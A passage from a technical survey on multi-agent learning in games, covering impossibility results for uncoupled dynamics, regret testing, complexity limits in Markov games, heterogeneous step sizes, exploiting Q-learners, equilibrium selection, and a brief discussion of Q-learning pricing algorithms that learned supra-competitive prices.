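This theorem does not strictly apply to smoothed best responses, because their rest points at a fixed temperature are Nash distributions, which generally aren't equilibria. In the original version of Jordan's game, the two coincide at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). At this point, the smoothed best-response dynamics with softmax have two eigenvalues with real part $-1+1/(4\tau)$, so policies that start nearby return if the temperature $\tau$ is above 1/4 and spiral away if it is below. In the neighbouring games, players must lower the temperature to get close to the equilibrium, which eventually makes the dynamics unstable.

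The proof also shows why the theorem does not conflict with the results for zero-sum and potential games. Step 2 changes one player's payoffs but not the others'. This is impossible in a zero-sum or common-interest game, where one player's payoffs determine the other's, and the potential in a potential game restricts which payoffs can occur together. Hart and Mas-Colell note that a special family of games in effect gives each player information about the others' payoffs. The players do not need to know which family they are in; their rule only has to work within that family and may fail elsewhere.

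*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) reviews work by Shamma and coauthors on learning rules that use some extra memory to react also to how fast the policies are changing. For any isolated equilibrium in which all players use all their actions, some rule of this kind converges to it from nearby, but no single rule does so in every game. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives two games with the same fully mixed equilibrium, which an anticipatory rule can reach in one game but not in the other.

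Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove (2023) removed the assumption that players ignore one another's payoffs. They prove that in some games, every continuous, deterministic rule that maps the current policies to the next ones fails to reach an equilibrium from some starting points. They use Conley index theory, which relates the shape of the sets where a system can settle to the shape of the whole space. The space of all policies has no holes, but in their main example the equilibria form a closed loop, and a continuous flow cannot draw the whole space into such a loop. That game is exceptional because it has infinitely many equilibria, but they prove a similar result for approximate equilibria, with a small enough tolerance, in a non-negligible set of games.

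### Random moves with a limited view of the past

A random rule does not follow a smooth flow, so players using one could in principle keep trying actions until they find an equilibrium. But no player can recognise an equilibrium alone. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, asked how much of the past players must remember for such a search to work. Their players see everyone's actions and know their own payoffs. The rules are stationary, meaning they do not depend on the stage number. Without this condition, players could use the first stages to signal their payoffs to one another, and uncoupledness would hardly restrict them.

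Remembering only the last stage is not enough, even to reach a pure equilibrium, in which each player always takes the same action. The following game shows why.

| | Column plays α | Column plays β | Column plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays α | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Row plays β | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Row plays γ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is for both to play γ. Suppose a rule always finds a pure equilibrium where one exists. Then a player who is best-replying must repeat its action, because the other player's payoffs might be such that the current pair is the only pure equilibrium. In this game at least one player is best-replying in every cell, so at most one player moves at a time. If neither plays γ, they cannot both switch to it at once. If only one plays γ, the other is best-replying and does not move. They therefore reach the equilibrium only if they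 start there.

Letting players remember the last two stages solves the problem in every game that has a pure equilibrium. A player repeats its action if each player's action was the same in both stages and its own was a best reply. Otherwise it chooses at random. All players therefore test their actions at the same time, and play stays at the first pure equilibrium that is played twice in a row. In the game above this takes about 103 stages on average.

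Mixed equilibria are harder to reach. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that, for any small enough $\varepsilon$ and any finite $R$, no uncoupled, stationary rule that uses only the last $R$ stages makes the players' action probabilities converge to an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium with probability 1 in every game.

We can see this by comparing matching pennies with a second game, in which Row has the same payoffs but Column always prefers action 1. Row should choose action 1 about half the time in matching pennies and nearly always in the second game. In both games, there are repeated runs of $R$ stages in which both players choose action 1. After such a run, Row's payoffs and remembered history are the same in both games, so Row must use the same probabilities in both, and these are wrong in at least one. No such pair exists among zero-sum games, where Row's payoffs determine Column's.

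The theorem fails if the players have a finite memory that they can stop updating. In Hart and Mas-Colell's construction, the players search for a sequence of $K$ joint actions and use the frequency of each action in it as a candidate policy. When the sequence repeats, any player who could gain much by deviating breaks the repetition. If nobody does, all players store the frequencies and play them forever, regardless of what they observe. Row can then remember which game it is in, even after a long run of action 1.

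### When players see only their own payoffs

These constructions depend on seeing the others' actions. Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, studies players who know only their own available actions and their own past actions and payoffs, which is full decentralisation in a repeated game. No single rule for such players makes play converge, with probability 1, to a pure equilibrium in almost all games that have one. This holds even if the players have unlimited memory and computing power. Babichenko does give a rule that leads to $\varepsilon$-equilibria.

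The players can reach an approximate equilibrium but not a pure one, because a pure equilibrium leaves no room for experimenting. Hart and Mas-Colell had already remarked that players who see only their payoffs must keep experimenting even when they seem to be at an equilibrium, since they have no other way to discover that they are not. Each experiment moves them away from a pure equilibrium, but an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium can include occasional random actions.

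*Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (Talebi, 2013) lists related results, most of them also by Babichenko. "Almost all games" means all games except those with coincidences such as exact ties between payoffs.

| What the players should reach | In which games | Possible from own payoffs alone? |
|---|---|---|
| A pure equilibrium, permanently | almost all that have one | no |
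| The same, if they also know the number of players | almost all that have one | yes |
| A pure equilibrium in a share $1-\varepsilon$ of stages | almost all that have one | yes |
| The same | all that have one | no, except with two players |
| An $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, permanently | almost all | yes |
| The same, with finite memory | all | no |
| An $\varepsilon$-equilibrium in a share $1-\varepsilon$ of stages | all | yes |

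The second row is surprising because the number of players gives no information about their payoffs. It shows that in some of these results, only a small difference separates what is possible from what is impossible.

Peyton Young's trial-and-error learning achieves the guarantee in the third row. Each player has a benchmark action and a benchmark payoff. A content player occasionally tries another action and adopts it if the payoff is higher than the benchmark. If a player's payoff falls although it has not changed its own action, another player must have changed theirs. The player waits one stage and, if its payoff is still below the benchmark, becomes discontented and searches by choosing actions at random. The higher an action's payoff, the more likely the player is to settle on it. The proof requires that every group of players can affect the payoff of someone outside it, so that a discontented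 player can disturb the others until they search too.

### Regret testing step by step

Trial-and-error learning finds only pure equilibria, which many games lack. Foster and Young's regret testing also finds mixed ones. Each player chooses from a finite list of policies, such as all those whose probabilities are multiples of 1/10. Play is divided into "days" of $s$ stages each.

1. At each stage of a day, draw an action from the current policy.
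2. With a small probability at each stage, ignore the policy and choose an action uniformly at random. This is the man's telephone call.
3. At the end of the day, calculate the average payoff from the ordinary stages and, for each action, its average payoff during the random trials. The second average minus the first estimates how much the player would have gained by taking that action all day. This is the player's estimated regret.
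4. If no regret exceeds a tolerance, keep the policy for the next day. Otherwise draw a new policy at random, in such a way that every policy on the list has some minimum probability.

Foster and Young prove that, for any finite two-player game and any $\varepsilon>0$, the players' behaviour is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ on every sufficiently late day. The result requires the tolerances and trial probabilities to be small enough, and the days and lists of policies to be long enough. At an equilibrium no action has a positive true regret, so the players change policy only when a day's regret estimates are misleading, which happens less often when days are longer. Away from equilibrium, at least one player keeps drawing new policies. Foster and Young have to show that the players find an equilibrium much faster than they leave one, which is not obvious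 because one player's search affects what the other observes.

The rule avoids each impossibility theorem in a different way. It is random, so the theorem about smooth flows does not apply. The current policy comes from an earlier random draw and is not a function of the last $R$ stages, so a long run of action 1 does not make Row forget that it has been mixing evenly. Finally, the players only need to be near an equilibrium most of the time.

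Germano and Lugosi extended the method to almost all games with any number of players. In their basic version, even a satisfied player occasionally draws a new policy. To reach an exact equilibrium with probability 1, the players go through a series of regimes with smaller and smaller tolerances, and those whose regrets are small search only near the policy they held at the end of the previous regime. In another version, players use only their own payoffs. All players must change regime at the same time, and Talebi conjectures that the method fails if they do not.

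### How slow random search is

Regret testing is a slightly informed form of exhaustive search. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the players use policies whose probabilities are multiples of 1/10, and each player makes random trials with probability 0.01. To estimate an action's average payoff with a standard error of at most 0.05, a player needs about 100 trials of it per day. The last column below multiplies the length of a day by the number of policy pairs to give the rough time two players would take to find one particular pair at random.

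| Actions per player | Policies per player | Pairs of policies | Stages per day | Stages to find one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66 | 4,356 | 30,000 | 130 million |
| 10 | 92,378 | 8.5 billion | 100,000 | $8.5\times10^{14}$ |

Several pairs may be close enough to equilibrium, which would shorten the search. In a Markov game, however, the players would have to search over whole stationary policies. With three actions in each of 20 states, each player would have $66^{20}$, or about $10^{36}$, policies to search.

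Germano and Lugosi's exact version is even slower. With the parameters Talebi reports, the third regime has a regret tolerance of about 0.13 and lasts billions of stages, and the fourth has a tolerance of about 0.06 and lasts more than $10^{16}$ stages. Such theorems show that convergence is possible, but the rules as they stand are too slow to use in a game of any size.

No uncoupled rule can avoid this in general. Hart and Mansour (2010) showed this using communication complexity, the number of bits that parties with separate information must exchange to solve a problem. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes uncoupled learning in these terms. Each player starts with only its own payoffs and reveals information only through its actions. In each stage, $n$ players with two actions each reveal $n$ bits, so a rule that always found an equilibrium within $T$ stages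 would let them find one by exchanging $nT$ bits. Such a rule cannot exist if finding an equilibrium requires more than $nT$ bits.

Hart and Mansour proved that the number of bits players must exchange to find a pure equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players, so no uncoupled rule reaches one in polynomial time in all games that have one. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) extended the exponential bound to mixed equilibria with a fixed positive tolerance. This extension is important because most known rules for general games aim at approximate equilibria. Both bounds hold even when players can see one another's actions, so they also apply to fully decentralised players. The $t^{-1/4}$ limit for zero-sum games is milder, since it slows the players down without making the time exponential.

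### Limits on computation

The communication bounds apply even to players with unlimited computing power. Other results, based on a class of search problems called PPAD, apply to anyone with limited computing power, even if they know every player's payoffs. In a typical PPAD problem, the input describes an enormous network of separate paths and loops and identifies one end of a path, and the task is to find another end. Another end must exist, but there may be no quick way to find it. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

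Computing a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary payoff table is PPAD-hard, and researchers generally believe that no algorithm can solve such problems in polynomial time. A common response is to aim for a coarse correlated equilibrium instead. This is a probability distribution $\sigma$ over joint actions, not necessarily independent across players, such that no player gains by ignoring it and committing in advance to one action $b$:

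$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\,r^i(a) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\,r^i(b,a^{-i}) \qquad\text{for every player } i \text{ and action } b.$$

In the shared game at B, for example, the players could toss a coin and both choose action 1 on heads and action 2 on tails. Each then receives 2 on average. If one player ignored the coin while the other followed it, that player would average only 1 by always choosing action 1 and 0 by always choosing action 2. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies the definition, but so do many other distributions.

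In a repeated game, a player's regret is the total reward that the best fixed action in hindsight would have earned minus what the player earned. A learning rule is no-regret if the average regret per stage tends to zero whatever the other players do. If all players use no-regret rules, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. The players can learn independently, each using only its own payoffs, and still converge quickly.

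This method does not carry over to Markov games. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that computing an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even with two players, a fixed discount factor and a fixed error tolerance. The problem remains hard in turn-based games, where only one player acts in each state. These games have no simultaneous actions to correlate, so a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is a stationary Nash equilibrium, and weakening the equilibrium concept doesn't make the problem easier.

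The difficulty comes from requiring the policy to be stationary. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first 44 stages carries less than 1% of the total weight. Someone who knows the game can ignore those later stages and work backwards from stage 44, solving one payoff table per state and stage with a linear programme. The resulting policy depends on the stage. A stationary policy must instead use the same values at every stage, and in a general-sum game no contraction leads to such values.

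In *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) proved that no polynomial-time rule that all players run independently gives each of them vanishing regret in every general-sum Markov game, unless PPAD-hard problems have polynomial-time algorithms. They measure regret against every alternative policy, including those that react to the history. The result holds even if the designer of the rule knows the game and there are only a few players.

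The players choose their actions independently in each of $T$ episodes, so their record of play is a mixture of only $T$ product policies. If all of them had low regret, this mixture would be a coarse correlated equilibrium with a short description. Foster, Golowich and Kakade's proof uses this equilibrium to compute an approximate Nash equilibrium of a normal-form game, which is a PPAD-hard problem. They also prove that when the game is unknown, the number of episodes needed for low regret grows exponentially with the number of players, regardless of computing power.

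These results do not affect zero-sum games, where each player's marginal of a coarse correlated equilibrium is already an equilibrium policy and Shapley's contraction finds the stationary values. For potential games, the two-timescale theorems guarantee convergence only in the limit and give no bound on how long it takes. The faster gradient methods rely on a potential function, which the hard games do not have.

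### Weaker targets within reach

Players can learn a coarse correlated equilibrium from their own rewards if they accept a policy that depends on time and on shared random numbers. V-learning (Jin, Liu, Wang and Yu, 2021) does this in episodic games, which restart after a fixed number of stages. For every state at every stage, each player estimates a value and runs a separate no-regret rule to choose actions. Players keep no table of joint actions, so the number of episodes needed grows with the largest number of actions any one player has, rather than with the number of joint actions.

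V-learning avoids the hardness result because its guarantee applies to a policy that the players assemble after learning, not to the policies they use while learning. To play the assembled policy, the players use a shared random number at every stage to select one of their earlier visits to the current state, and each player follows the policy it used at that visit. The resulting mixture can involve exponentially many combinations of policies, far more than the record of play contains. Playing this mixture requires a common source of random numbers, which fully decentralised players do not have.

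Restricting how the players affect one another also makes the problem easier. In *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, Etesami (2026) assumes that each player has its own local state, which changes only in response to its own actions. The players interact only through their rewards, which may depend in any way on everyone's states and actions. For example, robots might move independently but compete for the same resources. Each player sees only its own local state, action and reward, and aims to maximise its long-run average reward rather than a discounted sum.

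Etesami's method works with occupancy measures, which record the long-run share of time a player spends in each local state taking each action. If all players use stationary policies, their states are independent in the long run, so a player's average reward is linear in its own occupancy measure. The player's problem then resembles learning in a repeated game, except that the player does not know which occupancy measures are possible, because it does not know how its actions affect its local state. At every stage, the player does the following:

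1. Count the transition it has just observed.
2. Use the reward to estimate which changes to its occupancy measure would pay, after dividing by the probability of what it did.
3. Take one small step in that direction while staying within the occupancy measures that its data allow.

The player revises this allowed range only when the count for some local state and action reaches the next power of two. The range therefore stays fixed most of the time, and the players do not need common phases.

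With high probability, each player's average regret against any fixed stationary policy shrinks like $T^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. The bound assumes that the effect of each player's starting local state fades quickly under any policy and that the player keeps visiting all its local states. The bound depends on how long each player takes to cover its own states, not on the size of the joint state space, which would be ten billion for ten players with ten local states each.

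This is compatible with the result of Foster, Golowich and Kakade because a player who deviates cannot move the others into different states, and the comparison is only with fixed stationary policies. Stationary Nash equilibria remain PPAD-hard to compute in these games, even approximately. To reach one, Etesami assumes variational stability, which roughly means that from any set of policies, the changes each player would like to make to its own policy lead on balance towards the same equilibrium. With shrinking step sizes, the policies actually played then converge with high probability to an approximate equilibrium. This assumption is strong, and even the shared game at B violates it because that game has two separate pure equilibria.

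## Players who use different rules, and which equilibrium is reached

Most convergence theorems for fully decentralised learning assume that every player follows the same algorithm, often with identical step sizes. This assumption is odd because players may not know that others exist. Some theorems relax it but still require the players' learning speeds to be compatible. These speeds can also affect which equilibrium the players reach.

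### What the players' step sizes must have in common

In potential games, Maheshwari and colleagues let each player $i$ choose its own exploration probability, its own action-value steps $\alpha_i(n)$ and its own policy steps $\beta_i(n)$. For every pair of players $i$ and $j$, they require that

$$\frac{\beta_i(n)}{\alpha_j(n)}\to 0, \qquad \frac{\alpha_i(n)}{\alpha_j(n)} \text{ and } \frac{\beta_i(n)}{\beta_j(n)} \text{ stay between two positive constants.}$$

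Each player's policy must therefore change slowly compared with every player's value estimates, not only its own. Suppose player 1 uses step sizes of $n^{-0.6}$ for its action values and $n^{-0.7}$ for its policy, while player 2 uses $n^{-0.8}$ and $n^{-0.9}$. Each player's own two step sizes are well separated, but player 1's policy step is $n^{0.1}$ times player 2's action-value step, or about four times as large after a million updates. Player 2's action values therefore lag behind the changes in player 1's policy.

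Steps of the form $z_i n^{-c_1}$ and $y_i n^{-c_2}$, with $c_1<c_2$, satisfy both conditions. Players can use different constants $z_i$ and $y_i$, but they must all use the same exponents. If the players drew their exponents at random, as Leslie and Collins suggested for repeated games, they would almost certainly break the second condition.

Different constants do little harm in a potential game. Each player contributes a non-negative amount to the rise in the potential, and its relative speed only scales that amount, so a player who moves a tenth as fast contributes a tenth as much. The players could use common exponents without communicating by taking them from a published algorithm, but a player who designs its own rule cannot check that its exponents match the others'.

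### Mismatched learners in zero-sum games

In zero-sum Markov games, even a constant ratio between the players' step sizes can be a problem for convergence. Sayin and Cetiner (2021), in *On the Heterogeneity of Independent Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, study two-timescale fictitious play in which players see each other's actions. Let $d_\alpha$ be the limiting ratio of the players' step sizes for belief updates, smaller over larger, and $d_\beta$ the same ratio for value-table updates. The paper states that play converges to a stationary equilibrium if the discount factor satisfies $\gamma \le d_\alpha d_\beta$, but its proof requires strict inequality.

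In a repeated game, unequal learning speeds alone do not prevent convergence. Each player expects its best reply to earn at least the value of the game, and the excess depends on its belief about the opponent. The proof multiplies the faster-changing excess by $d_\alpha$ and adds the other player's excess. With this weighting, the payoffs from the players' current actions cancel, and the total falls to zero.

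In a Markov game, the players' value tables need not be exact opposites. Let $E$ be the largest absolute sum of their two estimates for any joint action. In the proof, unequal belief speeds can multiply the effect of this mismatch by $1/d_\alpha$, and unequal value speeds by a further $1/d_\beta$. Discounting multiplies it by $\gamma$, so $E$ is certain to shrink only if $\gamma/(d_\alpha d_\beta)$ is below 1.

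If one player's steps are twice as large as the other's at both speeds, the theorem requires a discount factor $\gamma$ below 0.25. At $\gamma=0.9$, with the same ratio at both speeds, the players' step sizes must be within about 5% of each other. Sayin and Cetiner tested ratios of 0.9 and 0.95 at $\gamma=0.8$, and the value estimates approached the equilibrium values. This setting satisfies their condition, so the test does not cover cases that violate it.

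Arslantas, Yuceel and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, study a family of learning rules that includes the fully decentralised method of Sayin and colleagues. A player may always see the opponent's actions, never see them, or see them with a fixed probability at each stage, and it may use exact or smoothed best responses. In a repeated zero-sum game, any two of these rules converge when played against each other if the ratio of their step sizes tends to a positive limit. For example, one player can use fictitious play while the other uses individual Q-learning.

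For Markov games, Arslantas and colleagues require the action-value steps to have a limiting ratio $d$, but the state-value steps may differ by any factor. In return, the discount factor must be below $d/2$. When the state-value steps have no common scale, the proof can no longer follow the sum of the players' value errors directly. It bounds the sum by twice the larger error, which adds a factor of 2. The players' value estimates then end up within

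$$\frac{2d+2\gamma-3\gamma d}{(1-\gamma)(d-2\gamma)}\sum_{i=1,2}\tau^i\ln|A^i|$$

of the equilibrium values, where $\tau^i$ is player $i$'s temperature and $|A^i|$ its number of actions. The two-state game, with $\gamma=0.5$, falls just outside the theorem even if the players' steps are identical.

| Result | Opponent's actions | Fast steps | Slow steps | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sayin and colleagues | unseen | identical | identical | below 1 |
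| Sayin and Cetiner | seen | limiting ratio $d_\alpha$ | limiting ratio $d_\beta$ | below $d_\alpha d_\beta$ |
| Arslantas and colleagues | seen, unseen or sometimes seen | limiting ratio $d$ | no common scale needed | below $d/2$ |

Arslantas and colleagues ran three tests in a game with two states, two actions per player, a discount factor of 0.3 and a temperature of 0.002. In the first two tests, one player saw all of the other's actions, while the other saw none in the first and about half in the second. In the third, both players saw all of each other's actions but used slightly different step sizes, with ratios of about 0.92 and 0.96. The value estimates stayed within the theorem's bounds, which are about 0.02 here, and converged faster when the second player saw some of its opponent's actions than when it saw none. But a discount factor of 0.3 gives later states little weight, so the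 game is close to a repeated one.

All these rules learn state values slowly and respond immediately to the current action values. The theorems do not cover an opponent who updates its policy slowly, follows a policy gradient or holds its policy fixed in phases, but they do not show that such pairings fail.

### Giving one player the slow role

In *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) give the two players different learning rates. The players play repeated episodes of a zero-sum Markov game, and each sees only the state and its own actions and rewards. If one player's learning rate is much smaller than the other's, policy gradient leads to an equilibrium policy after a finite number of samples. They state that such a difference is necessary for their method.

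The repeated zero-sum game with B's rewards shows why it helps. If Row plays action 1 with probability $x$ and Column with probability $y$, Row expects $6(x-\tfrac13)(y-\tfrac13)+\tfrac13$ per stage. When both follow their gradients at equal speed,

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=6\big(y-\tfrac13\big), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-6\big(x-\tfrac13\big),$$

and the policies circle the equilibrium at a constant distance.

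If Column learns much faster, it moves almost at once to $y=0$ whenever $x$ is above 1/3, and Row's gradient becomes −2. Whenever $x$ is below 1/3, Column moves to $y=1$, and Row's gradient becomes +4. Both gradients push $x$ towards 1/3. Column keeps switching between its two actions and matches its equilibrium policy only on average, playing action 1 a third of the time.

Sayin and colleagues call such an asymmetry implicit coordination, because somebody has to decide who reacts quickly. This seems right, since two players can each run a fast and a slow update by following the same instructions, but they cannot both take the slow role. If each chose a role by tossing a coin, half of all pairs would end up with equal speeds. A player who doesn't know it has an opponent would not know there was a role to choose.

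### Steering a learner that ignores its opponent

An opponent may also know the learner's rule and plan around it. *Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) calculates how much such an opponent, the strategist, can gain in repeated games. The learner updates its estimate for the action it took with a constant step size of 0.05, and chooses its next action by softmax at temperature 0.01. The strategist knows every payoff and the learner's rule and initial estimates, so it can reproduce the learner's estimates exactly by watching the actions.

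These estimates determine the probabilities of the learner's next action, and the strategist's action affects how the estimates change. The strategist therefore faces an MDP whose state is the learner's list of action values. This state is continuous, so Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin divide the range of each estimate into 100 intervals, or 20 when there are two learners, and solve the resulting finite problem by dynamic programming.

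A prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from Arslan and Yüksel's test illustrates the steering. Each player receives 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 2 and the cooperator receives −1. Suppose the learner values cooperation at 0.2 and defection at 0.

1. If the strategist defects while the learner cooperates, the learner's estimate for cooperation falls to 0.14.
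2. If the strategist then cooperates, the estimate recovers to about 0.18.
3. By defecting in two stages out of every five, the strategist can keep the estimate above 0.12, and it settles into a cycle between about 0.16 and 0.24. At this temperature, the learner then defects less than once in 100,000 stages.

The strategist averages 1.4 per stage and the learner 0.2. Against an opponent who really defected at random 40% of the time, the learner would earn 1.2 by defecting. It doesn't discover this because it rarely defects, and if it defected more often, the strategist could defect in response until the estimate fell again.

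The rationality theorem does not apply here because it requires the opponent's policy to settle down, and the strategist's policy keeps responding to the learner's estimates. Step sizes that shrink over time would not solve the problem, because a learner that averages all past payoffs still prefers cooperation until the strategist has cheated about as many times as it has cooperated.

The table gives the strategist's payoffs in the experiments, compared with its payoffs when it also used Q-learning.

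| Game | Using Q-learning | Planning against the learners |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.1041 | 0.2051 |
| Two-player zero-sum, four actions each | 0.4465 | 0.5340 |
| Two learners with aligned interests | 0.1593 | 0.2396 |
| Two learners with opposed interests | −0.1470 | −0.0810 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the frequency of cooperation fell from 95% to 60%. The doubled payoff is mostly an early gain, because with a discount factor of 0.8 the first 20 stages carry nearly 99% of the weight. The frequencies describe a different part of the run. When interests were aligned, the strategist steered the learners to a better outcome, and they gained as much as it did.

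The calculated plans may not be optimal. For two actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, the paper's bound on the error from using 100 intervals is about 350, although no discounted value exceeds 5. The experiment with two strategists suggests that the approximation matters. One strategist earned 0.4995 against a Q-learner with opposite payoffs and 0.5092 when that opponent also planned ahead. A third player used Q-learning in both cases. With exact solutions, the strategist could not have earned more when its opponent planned ahead.

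*Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (Overman, 2026) isolates the benefit of timing. The learner follows replicator dynamics, which continuously shift weight towards actions that would have done well so far. Its opponent, Row, earns nothing from action 1, but playing it makes the learner's action 2 more attractive. Row's action 2 earns 1 whenever the learner plays its own action 2. With a learning rate of 4 divided by the length of the game, the best constant policy earns Row an average of 0.50. Row can average 0.55 by playing action 1 for the first 20% of the game and action 2 for the rest.

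A planner gains no such benefit from timing against replicator dynamics in zero-sum games, where a constant policy is optimal. In other games, Overman proves that even approximating the best achievable reward can be NP-hard, so there is probably no fast algorithm that works for all of them. This hardness gives learners little protection in small games. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) reports that in certain games a planner can also exploit some no-regret learners to earn more than it could by announcing a fixed policy and letting the learner best-respond.

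An exploiter does not need to know the learner's rule in advance. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two methods that train agents to influence how others learn: LOLA, which uses an explicit model of the opponent's updates, and M-FOS, which does not.

A learner can instead aim for a guarantee against exploitation. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) discusses Nash-value regret, which compares the learner's rewards with the equilibrium value, whatever the opponent does. For a variant of V-learning, this regret grows at most like $K^{2/3}$ over $K$ episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks at least as fast as $K^{-1/3}$. Such a learner is safe in the long run, but it may miss the chance to exploit a weak opponent.

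### Which equilibrium the players reach

Even if all players follow the same rule and nobody plans ahead, they may settle on action 2 in both states of the common-interest version of the two-state game. Each state then has value 2, which is the immediate reward of 1 plus half the next state's value of 2. This is an equilibrium because a player who deviates for one stage gets only $-1+1=0$.

If the players choose action 1 at B and still match at A, the values satisfy

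$$v_A = 1+\tfrac18 v_A+\tfrac38 v_B, \qquad v_B = 3+\tfrac14(v_A+v_B),$$

which gives $v_A = 10/3$ and $v_B=46/9$. A one-stage deviation is worth only 8/9 at A and 10/9 at B, so this is an equilibrium too. It does not matter which action the players match on at A.

The outcome therefore depends on what happens at B, where a player prefers action 1 if its partner plays it with probability above 1/3. If the players follow Maheshwari and colleagues' slow policy updates with accurate action values and equal speeds, they reach the better equilibrium when both start with a probability of playing action 1 above 1/3, and the worse one when both start below it.

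If one probability, $x$, starts above 1/3 and the other, $y$, starts below it, then at first $x$ falls towards zero while $y$ rises towards one. The players reach the better equilibrium if $y$ passes 1/3 before $x$ does, which happens when the starting values satisfy $2x+y>1$. In total, five sixths of starting points lead to the better equilibrium.

Unequal learning speeds can change which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose player 1 starts by playing action 1 with probability 0.2 and player 2 with probability 0.9. At equal speeds, player 1's probability rises past 1/3 long before player 2's falls that far, and they reach the better equilibrium. If player 2 learns ten times as fast, its probability falls below 1/3 first, and both end up on action 2. When one player is extremely fast, only the slow player's starting point matters, and the share of starting points that lead to the better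 equilibrium falls to two thirds.

Early luck can also decide which equilibrium the players reach. Maheshwari and colleagues start every policy at an even mix of actions, which favours action 1 at B. But if the first fast and slow step sizes are both 1, a single observation replaces the old estimate and the whole policy. With probability 1/4, the players match on action 2 on their first visit to B, and both then adopt it. If each explores with probability 0.1, they then try action 1 together only once in 400 visits on average. Smaller initial step sizes would reduce this risk.

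With smoothed best responses, a high starting temperature can help players reach the better equilibrium. At B, the players have a single Nash distribution above a temperature of about 0.64, and it strongly favours action 1. If they begin above this temperature and cool slowly enough, they can follow that distribution towards the better equilibrium. If they begin at 0.1, they can settle near either equilibrium.

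This works because action 1 is the better reply to a partner who mixes evenly. The action that can pay the most isn't always the better reply. Take a repeated game in which action 2 always pays 2, while action 1 pays 3 if the partner also chooses it and 0 otherwise. Against an even mix, action 1 pays 1.5 on average, so players who start there move to action 2. This is a potential game whose potential is highest when both choose action 2, even though both would earn more at the other equilibrium. Yongacoglu and colleagues' search rule would favour the better equilibrium, but it needs long phases and a good memory of past scores.

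### Q-learners that set prices

The outcome that independent learners reach matters in markets, where a good outcome for firms can mean high prices for their customers. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020), Q-learning algorithms set the prices of competing firms and learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one firm cut its price, the others cut theirs too, and prices then gradually recovered.

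These algorithms are not fully decentralised in the strict sense, because each one's state includes its rivals' recent prices, so it observes their actions one stage late. This also makes punishment possible, so high prices can be an equilibrium. Cooperation can likewise be an equilibrium in Arslan and Yüksel's prisoner's dilemma, where the state records whether both players cooperated.

Without such a state, cooperation needs another explanation. Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin cite work by Banchio and Mantegazza in which Q-learners came to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, although defecting always gives a higher payoff. Their own experiment had a similar result, with 95% cooperation between the two Q-learners. This cooperation is not an equilibrium of the stage game, and the learners cannot punish a defector because their estimates contain no record of past actions.

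Outdated estimates can produce this result. With the payoffs used above, suppose both players value cooperation at 1 and still value defection at 0, because each last defected when the other was defecting too. At a temperature of 0.01, each defects with probability of about $e^{-100}$, so neither discovers that defecting alone would yield 2. A firm that relies on this kind of cooperation is easy to exploit. Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin suggest that this risk could discourage firms from using Q-learning to try to keep prices high.

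Maheshwari and colleagues' method would remove the outdated estimates through constant exploration. If each player explores with probability 0.1 and the other player is cooperating, defection is worth 1.9 and cooperation is worth 0.9, so both policies move towards defection. The players then reach the equilibrium of the stage game, where each receives 0, while the Q-learners who stopped exploring continue to receive 1.
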